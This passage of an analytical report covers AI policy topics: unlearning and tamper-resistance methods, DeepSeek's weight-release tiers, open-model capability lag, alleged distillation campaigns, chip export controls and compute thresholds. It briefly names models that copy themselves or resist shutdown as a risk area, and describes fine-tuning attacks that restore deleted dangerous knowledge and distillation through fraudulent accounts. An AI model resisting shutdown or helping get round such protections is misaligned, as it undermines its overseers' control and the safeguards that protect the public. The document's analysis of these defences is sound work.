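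The researchers then simulated an attack by training the stripped models on about 0.5 million tokens from the deleted subject. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while a model treated with unlearning recovered most of what it had lost. But the attack used only about an eightieth as much text as the original training had on each subject, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to cause partial recovery. Resistance grew as they scaled the models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, partly because they kept the attack the same size while the training data grew.

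GRAM is still far from use. Nobody has tested it at frontier scale or checked whether later stages of training undo the separation. The tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied GRAM to any Claude model and may never do so.

Another approach makes it harder to teach a model the knowledge that filtering left out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered data, but at intervals updated the weights to make the models worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one as after filtering alone. As models grew, the damage to their other knowledge became smaller relative to this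 benefit. How much protection a factor of 20 gives depends on how few tokens the attack needed after filtering alone, and a one-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards.

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) pursues the same goal by conditioning a model before release. It defines success as a model that stays poor at the forbidden subject even after an attacker has trained it, and stays good at everything else. So far, no method has met both conditions in a published test on a frontier model. These protections can make misuse harder, and some take little enough effort to be worth adopting now, but they do not yet justify releasing a model that would be too dangerous to release without them.

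### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide which weights to release. The company says it remains committed to open weights, but it now requires separate approvals for hosting a model and publishing its weights, so it may judge a model safe enough to offer on its website but not to release for download.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, including models that copy themselves or resist shutdown. In each area, staff ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on the release channel reduce the risk enough (赵, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, 2026). They also test every candidate for open release without the safeguards used on the hosted version (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable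 model weights*, 2026).

They then place the model in one of three tiers for each risk area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models at the time. They don't use overall benchmark rankings, because a mediocre model could still be the best at one dangerous task.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
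| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, protective measures, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Not allowed unless the red-line analysis documents a safety margin; the committee must also approve |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. The margin at L3 is the distance between that line and the risk remaining after all protective measures. For L2 models, DeepSeek prefers measures that still work after release, which would favour filtering over hosted classifiers. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

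DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams including safety, legal and product. It may invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The people who evaluate models must be independent of those who manage releases, and each model card must state which risks DeepSeek assessed and why it decided to publish.

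Much still depends on trust. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Outsiders may learn that a margin exists but not how large it is. The policy also lists licence and acceptable-use terms among its protections, although DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict what people use them for. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises that conflict with their commercial interests.

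Another weakness of the tiers is that they loosen as rivals advance. Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that equals the best closed models at hacking. The model falls into L3, and DeepSeek withholds the weights. If Moonshot then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis, though it is no safer than before. This can be defended on grounds of marginal risk, since withholding a weaker model achieves little once a stronger one is available. But if several developers follow the same rule, each release relaxes the conditions for the next.

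DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to each risk as well as its marginal one, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. However, a model's tier depends only on how it compares with other models. Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro suggests how this could work in practice. Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area tested, which would put it in L1, but also warned that its weak resistance to attack could make it risky to deploy without external guardrails.

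## How far open models lag and how their developers catch up

DeepSeek's release policy depends on how each new model compares with the best current open-weight and closed models. Several research groups and two governments make such comparisons. Their 2026 estimates of how far leading open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from two to ten months.

### Measuring the lag

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. A lag measured this way gives the age of the closed models that the best open-weight model can already match. People usually want to know how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until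 it happens.

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since January 2023, open-weight models had reached the same scores about three months later than closed models on average (3.5 months in the detailed calculation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3). At times there was hardly any lag. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was on a par with the leading closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

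Epoch AI repeated the exercise for January to May 2026 with a different method and found an average lag of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the method changed and the uncertainty is wide.

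*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each record-setting open-weight model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis index. The record holder in June 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3. This method measures the lag only on days when a new release has just shortened it, whereas Epoch AI's daily average also includes the weeks between releases.

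Another analysis, from around May 2026, separated public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones. It covered 17 benchmarks and set score thresholds roughly every five percentage points. It measured the lag as the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

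Governments care most about dangerous abilities, especially hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

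AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar conclusions. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability and matched Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. In October, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months on its cyber index, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. It also found a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

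| Source and date | What it tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | General index | 3 on average |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| 17-benchmark analysis, about May 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis, about May 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
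| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

### Why the measurements disagree

The measured lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, varies by test. It was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks. In the simulated network attack, it made less progress than a Claude model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best model of its time. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind overall.

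One likely cause is that developers prepare their models for public benchmarks. A benchmark's questions and answers can also leak into the training data by accident. Developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. Developers of closed models do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do it more aggressively.

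CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 give some support to this. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, so comparing the odds of success is fairer. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. Claude Opus 4.8's odds, however, were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so leakage alone cannot explain the results.

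Private benchmarks can make the lag look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through independent hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed developers have also had access to parts of some "private" benchmarks.

How far open models lag probably depends just as much on the task. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American institutes then jointly tested its hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome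 browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so in about 20.

Most of these measurements also measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had it for months. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, suggest that Anthropic may have finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Counting from release is better for estimating when criminals will get an ability without safeguards, since defenders can start preparing then, but counting from the end of training is better for judging how far apart the developers are.

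Researchers disagree about whether the lag is growing. AISI found that it had shrunk since 2025, while the 17-benchmark analysis found that it had grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agentic era, when Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each era, but they have only three eras to compare, and the result depends on the starting model. If the latest era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time is six months.

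Open-weight models probably lag closed models by three to four months on familiar public tests, and often by six months or more on long or unfamiliar tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scores close to Claude Fable 5.2 on public tests but far below it on Amazon's private set of very long tasks.

### Following is cheaper than leading

Even a lag of eight months is short for developers with so few chips. Part of the explanation is that a leader has to find out what works, while followers that know which experiments succeeded can skip most of the failures. OpenAI probably spent most of its research and training compute in 2024 on experiments rather than final training runs.

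Followers learn what works in several ways. They can read published methods, such as DeepSeek's V3 report, which describes the model's design in enough detail for other engineers to copy it. Moonshot built K3 on the same general idea of many small experts. Researchers also change jobs and talk to one another. Followers can learn from a released product even when its maker explains nothing. OpenAI's launch of o1-preview showed that training a model to reason at length before answering was worth the expense. Other laboratories were already publishing research on the subject, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months after the launch.

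Cloutier and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance and pulls ahead, then its rivals work out what it did and copy it. Open-weight developers can also build directly on one another's models, as Prime Intellect did when it trained INTELLECT-2 from Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

### What falling training costs explain

Developers that lag also benefit from time, because better designs, data and training methods reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given ability. This trend is known as algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year.

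Suppose a developer can spend a tenth as much compute on a model as the leader did. If it relies on efficiency alone, it has to wait until the required compute has fallen tenfold:

12 months × log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 15 months

That is well above every measured lag in the table. Efficiency gains reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.8 in four months (6^(4/12)), so one would expect a four-month lag from a developer with more than half the leader's compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in four months only if efficiency improved a thousandfold a year.

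A tenth of the training compute is a realistic figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one-eleventh as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error.

Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, however, and compute only loosely predicts a model's ability. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times as many as GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147.4.

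### Where the missing months come from

Some of the discrepancy disappears if the true lag is longer than the lag measured on public tests. The middle of the range on private benchmarks is nine months. In that time, efficiency gains reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.8, which shrinks a tenfold disadvantage to 2.6-fold. If leaders also hold their models for about four months before release, followers have 13 months to catch up, and the disadvantage shrinks to 1.4-fold. Thirteen months is somewhat generous, because open-weight developers also need time to test and release their models.

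The disadvantage in compute per model may also be much smaller than the disadvantage in chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. He added that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high, and that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress.

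An H100 running at 30 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed performs about 6 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The number of chips needed for 10²⁶ operations in 100 days is:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 19,000

That is little more than 1 per cent of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies together owned about fifty times as many. Leading developers use most of their chips to serve customers, run experiments and train other models, but a smaller company can put a much larger share of its chips into one training run.

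Moonshot has not said how much text it used to train Kimi K3. If it used 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the 6ND rule gives:

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a fifth of Kaplan's figure. With a fivefold disadvantage instead of a tenfold one, efficiency gains alone would close the gap in 11 months. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It may help the leaders mainly by letting them run more experiments and make the next advance first.

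Some lagging developers may also have more chips than outsiders know about. In July 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips that American rules barred it from having, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

Together these factors could plausibly explain a lag of eight or nine months. They don't explain as well why the lag is only three or four months on public benchmarks. Training models for the tests accounts for some of that difference, and distillation probably does too.

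### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer that can reach the teacher only through an API typically works like this:

1. It prepares a large set of prompts that call for the ability it wants, such as fixing faulty programs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
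4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time, just as it trained the student on ordinary text.

A developer who has the teacher model's weights can distill it more effectively than one who has only API access. At each step the teacher computes a probability for every possible next token, and the developer can train the student to match all of them. An API usually returns only the chosen token, which carries much less information.

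Distillation saves compute because the student model does not have to find good answers by trial and error. If a model solves a type of task once in a hundred attempts, reinforcement learning takes about a hundred attempts to produce one success, while a teacher model supplies a worked solution immediately.

The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning by writing new tasks for the student to practise on or by grading the student's attempts. Grading is useful where no program can check the answer, as with an essay or a business plan.

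Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use and, in Claude's case, doing so from a country where Anthropic does not sell access.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these details:

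| Developer | Exchanges | What it was allegedly after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and replies that would pass Chinese censorship |

According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which would give a model trained on the answers the method as well as the result. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic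 to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and traces of the infrastructure they used. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic also says other companies sometimes saw the same actors on their own platforms. It published only totals and one approximate example of a prompt, so outsiders can't check the claim.

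In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic told American officials or lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against it so far.

Chen and Zhang report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment by publication.

In July, Kratsios, a senior White House official, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on eight months of abuse, mentions one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. In September, American security agencies also accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot of systematic copying, according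 to OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026).

In February OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to extract data from its servers, according to *OpenAI Accuses DeepSeek of "Free-Riding" on US AI Innovation Through Model Distillation* (2026). In July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs. By 30 September the company had accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale, Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

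### How China has responded

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations over Kimi K3 as baseless. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said the United States had offered no evidence and had ignored how soon Chinese models appear after American ones. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.

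Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is common across the industry and that the allegations were meant to hold China back. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) likewise describes it as a widely accepted practice that American companies have recast as theft.

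The argument that everyone does it is partly right, but it is no defence against the specific charge of using false accounts to get round a ban. The ministry's point about timing is stronger. Because of the June suspension, the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 days before Moonshot launched K3. In that time Moonshot could have collected answers and used them in the last stages of training, especially if it worked as fast as MiniMax allegedly did, but it could hardly have built the whole model on them. But earlier Claude models were available for much longer, and Anthropic's February allegations against Moonshot concern those models.

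### How much distillation contributes

Distillation can work well, as it did when DeepSeek trained a Qwen2.5 model on R1's outputs. DeepSeek reports using about 800,000 examples, so a student model does not need an enormous number.

By that standard, the 3.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot and the 13 million attributed to MiniMax are large enough to matter. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number it used to distil its own model, and seem unlikely to explain much of its success. These counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so the true totals could be higher.

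Even the largest distillation campaign could not replace ordinary training. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 80 billion, about half a per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. The developer still needs a strong base model, and has to pay to train one or start from someone else's open weights. Distillation mostly improves how well the model uses the knowledge already in it.

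The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This is plausible because Anthropic's classifiers block many answers about hacking, and a model distilled from Anthropic's models can't learn from blocked answers. But K3 would show the same pattern if its developer had concentrated on popular coding tasks, so the pattern is weak evidence of distillation.

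Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that several researchers were unconvinced by the case against Moonshot, citing a lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's technical innovations instead. Both explanations could be true, since a developer can design a better model and also train it on a rival's outputs.

Anthropic claims that the progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion and uses it to argue for stricter controls on chip exports. Testing the claim properly would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do. The allegation of large-scale distillation is fairly credible, because Anthropic's account is specific and OpenAI has made similar complaints, but any estimate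 of how many months distillation saved these laboratories is still a guess.

### Why distillation ties open models to closed ones

A developer that relies on distillation can't start until a stronger model is available to learn from. It then has to collect that model's answers, train on them and test the result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a post the company published in July that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but cannot let them match or overtake it.

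That is probably right about distillation alone. A student can still overtake its teacher on particular tasks if its developer adds reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own successful attempts. K3's lead in website building shows that an open-weight model can beat the best closed models on some tasks, whatever its developer trained it on.

This dependence also means that closed developers fund some of their competitors' progress. Any customer account could be used for distillation, and the measures that would prevent this are costly. Anthropic now looks for suspicious patterns across accounts, checks some kinds of customer more strictly and shares information with other companies. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers, which is difficult because a good answer is useful for both. Congress is considering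 laws against this kind of distillation.

Closed developers can also learn from open-weight models. Anyone can distil an open-weight model without false accounts, and can use its full output probabilities instead of just its text. If the Chinese ministry is right that American companies do this, open releases are helping closed developers, though a leading developer has less to learn from a model weaker than its own.

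Closed developers can protect an ability most effectively by not selling it widely. Few people can use Claude Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Cyber, so distillers have far fewer ways to reach them than they had with earlier Claude models. If the leading developers reserve more of their best models for vetted customers, open-weight developers will have to make more of the next advances themselves and will probably fall further behind in those abilities.

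## What governments can control: chips, training runs and published weights

A government that wants to limit who can build or use powerful AI can act on chips, training runs or finished weights. Chips are the easiest to control because they are physical goods that very few factories can make. Published weights are the hardest to control. Kimi K3's weights fit on one hard drive, and anyone who has them can send a copy abroad in an afternoon.

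### Why regulators start with chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute is easier to regulate than data, algorithms or weights. Large amounts are detectable, because a frontier training run needs thousands of chips and many megawatts of power. Epoch AI finds the largest datacentres from satellite images and permits, and a government can presumably do at least as well. Compute is also excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell a chip, and two companies can't both use the chip's full capacity at once, whereas copying a file leaves the owner's copy intact. Regulators can count compute in chips or operations, but nobody has a good unit for the quality of data or the skill of engineers. Finally, very few firms supply it. Most leading chip designers depend on TSMC, which depends on ASML.

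A government can therefore find out who is able to train a frontier model, steer chips towards some users and away from others, and cut off supplies to companies that break its rules. Sastry and colleagues caution that the compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, since a small model trained on biological data could be more hazardous than a much larger chatbot. They also recommend exempting small-scale computing from these controls, because governments can abuse their power over chips.

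### American export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules limit chip performance and also cover chipmaking equipment, notably ASML's EUV machines, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They apply to anyone who ships the chips, including foreign resellers. They also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because American technology is used to design and make them.

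In January 2026 the US government relaxed its rules on exporting Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's computing speed and more memory, to China. It now considers each application individually and collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. American officials approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China out of 3.4 million requested, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

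If all these chips were H200s, they would nearly double the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Some were AMD chips, so the actual increase may be smaller.

Most of the American-licensed H200s have not reached mainland China, largely because the Chinese government wants its companies to depend less on American technology and approves imports case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that companies had to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those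 600,000 chips had already passed the American controls. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China and had no current plans to resume.

### Smuggled chips

Export controls apply when someone sells or ships a chip, but they don't show where it is a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect whether it was diverted through other countries, but give them no way to do either.

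Criminal cases show how chips are diverted. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals living in California with sending Nvidia chips to China through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. In October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China by similar routes, with papers that falsely stated who would use them. *5G CATS* (2026), which proposes using mobile networks to authorise chips, notes that investigators in such cases reconstructed the route months or years later from shipping and payment records.

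Epoch AI used indictments and investigative reporting to trace nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had gone missing or reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total higher, with a median estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. Its highest plausible figure is more than five times its lowest. CNAS's earlier *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gave an even wider range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024 alone.

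China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons too, so the gap supports the other evidence of smuggling but doesn't prove much on its own.

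Some smuggling accusations remain disputed. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that linked a network of Chinese companies to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean datacentre company. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and cites inspections by American and Malaysian officials. Nvidia says it investigated and "debunked" the claims against Megaspeed last year. But the Commerce Department later handed its own investigation to the Justice Department, according to *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (China Money Network, 2026).

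### Rented chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could use restricted chips without smuggling them, by renting them in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a Chinese company could therefore use chips in a Malaysian datacentre even if shipping those chips to China required a licence.

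A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas datacentre if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a datacentre starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Owners and operators already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

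The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is a low limit. The main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.664 million chip-hours on chips with the same peak speed, so 760 of them would need about five months to complete it. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so a Chinese company that rented 32 H100s abroad to run a private copy of Kimi K3 would be well under the limit.

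A customer could try to stay below the rule's threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several hosts and connecting them with low-communication training. The rule adds together the capacity of "linked" datacentres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to work as a unified whole. The rule may formally cover this arrangement, but each host would see only its own share of the work.

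Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, are exempt. This is a sizeable gap for a company like ByteDance, because chips that rank videos can also train language models, and the host has to know which its customer is using them for.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies are exempt there if they file monthly reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and new licence requirements. The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

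### What the controls have done to Chinese developers

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that restrictions on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing chips in China at the scale needed for AI. The software for Chinese chips is also less stable and less well documented than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they can use domestic ones at a higher cost.

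Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best closed model on public tests. The controls probably do more to limit how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve than to stop them from training one strong model. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 34,000 H100s for 100 days at the speed DeepSeek's chips reached in training V3. That is a small share of the chips in China. But Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers when K3 proved popular.

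The shortage may also encourage developers to publish their weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) gives limited access to chips as one reason for open releases, because a company with few chips has difficulty serving users while training its next model. Once the weights are public, hosts elsewhere can serve those users on their own chips. If this is right, American chip controls have helped cause the open releases that some American officials now want to restrict.

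### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators also use compute to decide which developers must follow safety rules. A developer can estimate how many operations training will take before it begins, but can measure the model's abilities only afterwards. Three laws set compute thresholds for this purpose.

| Law | Threshold, operations | Whom it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Developers anywhere that offer the model in the EU | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
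| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Developers of such models, with the heaviest duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ | Large developers of frontier models | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The EU Act presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough that it could affect the whole European market, but the developer can argue that its model doesn't. All three laws apply mainly to developers, and someone who only uses or hosts an unmodified model has few duties under these provisions.

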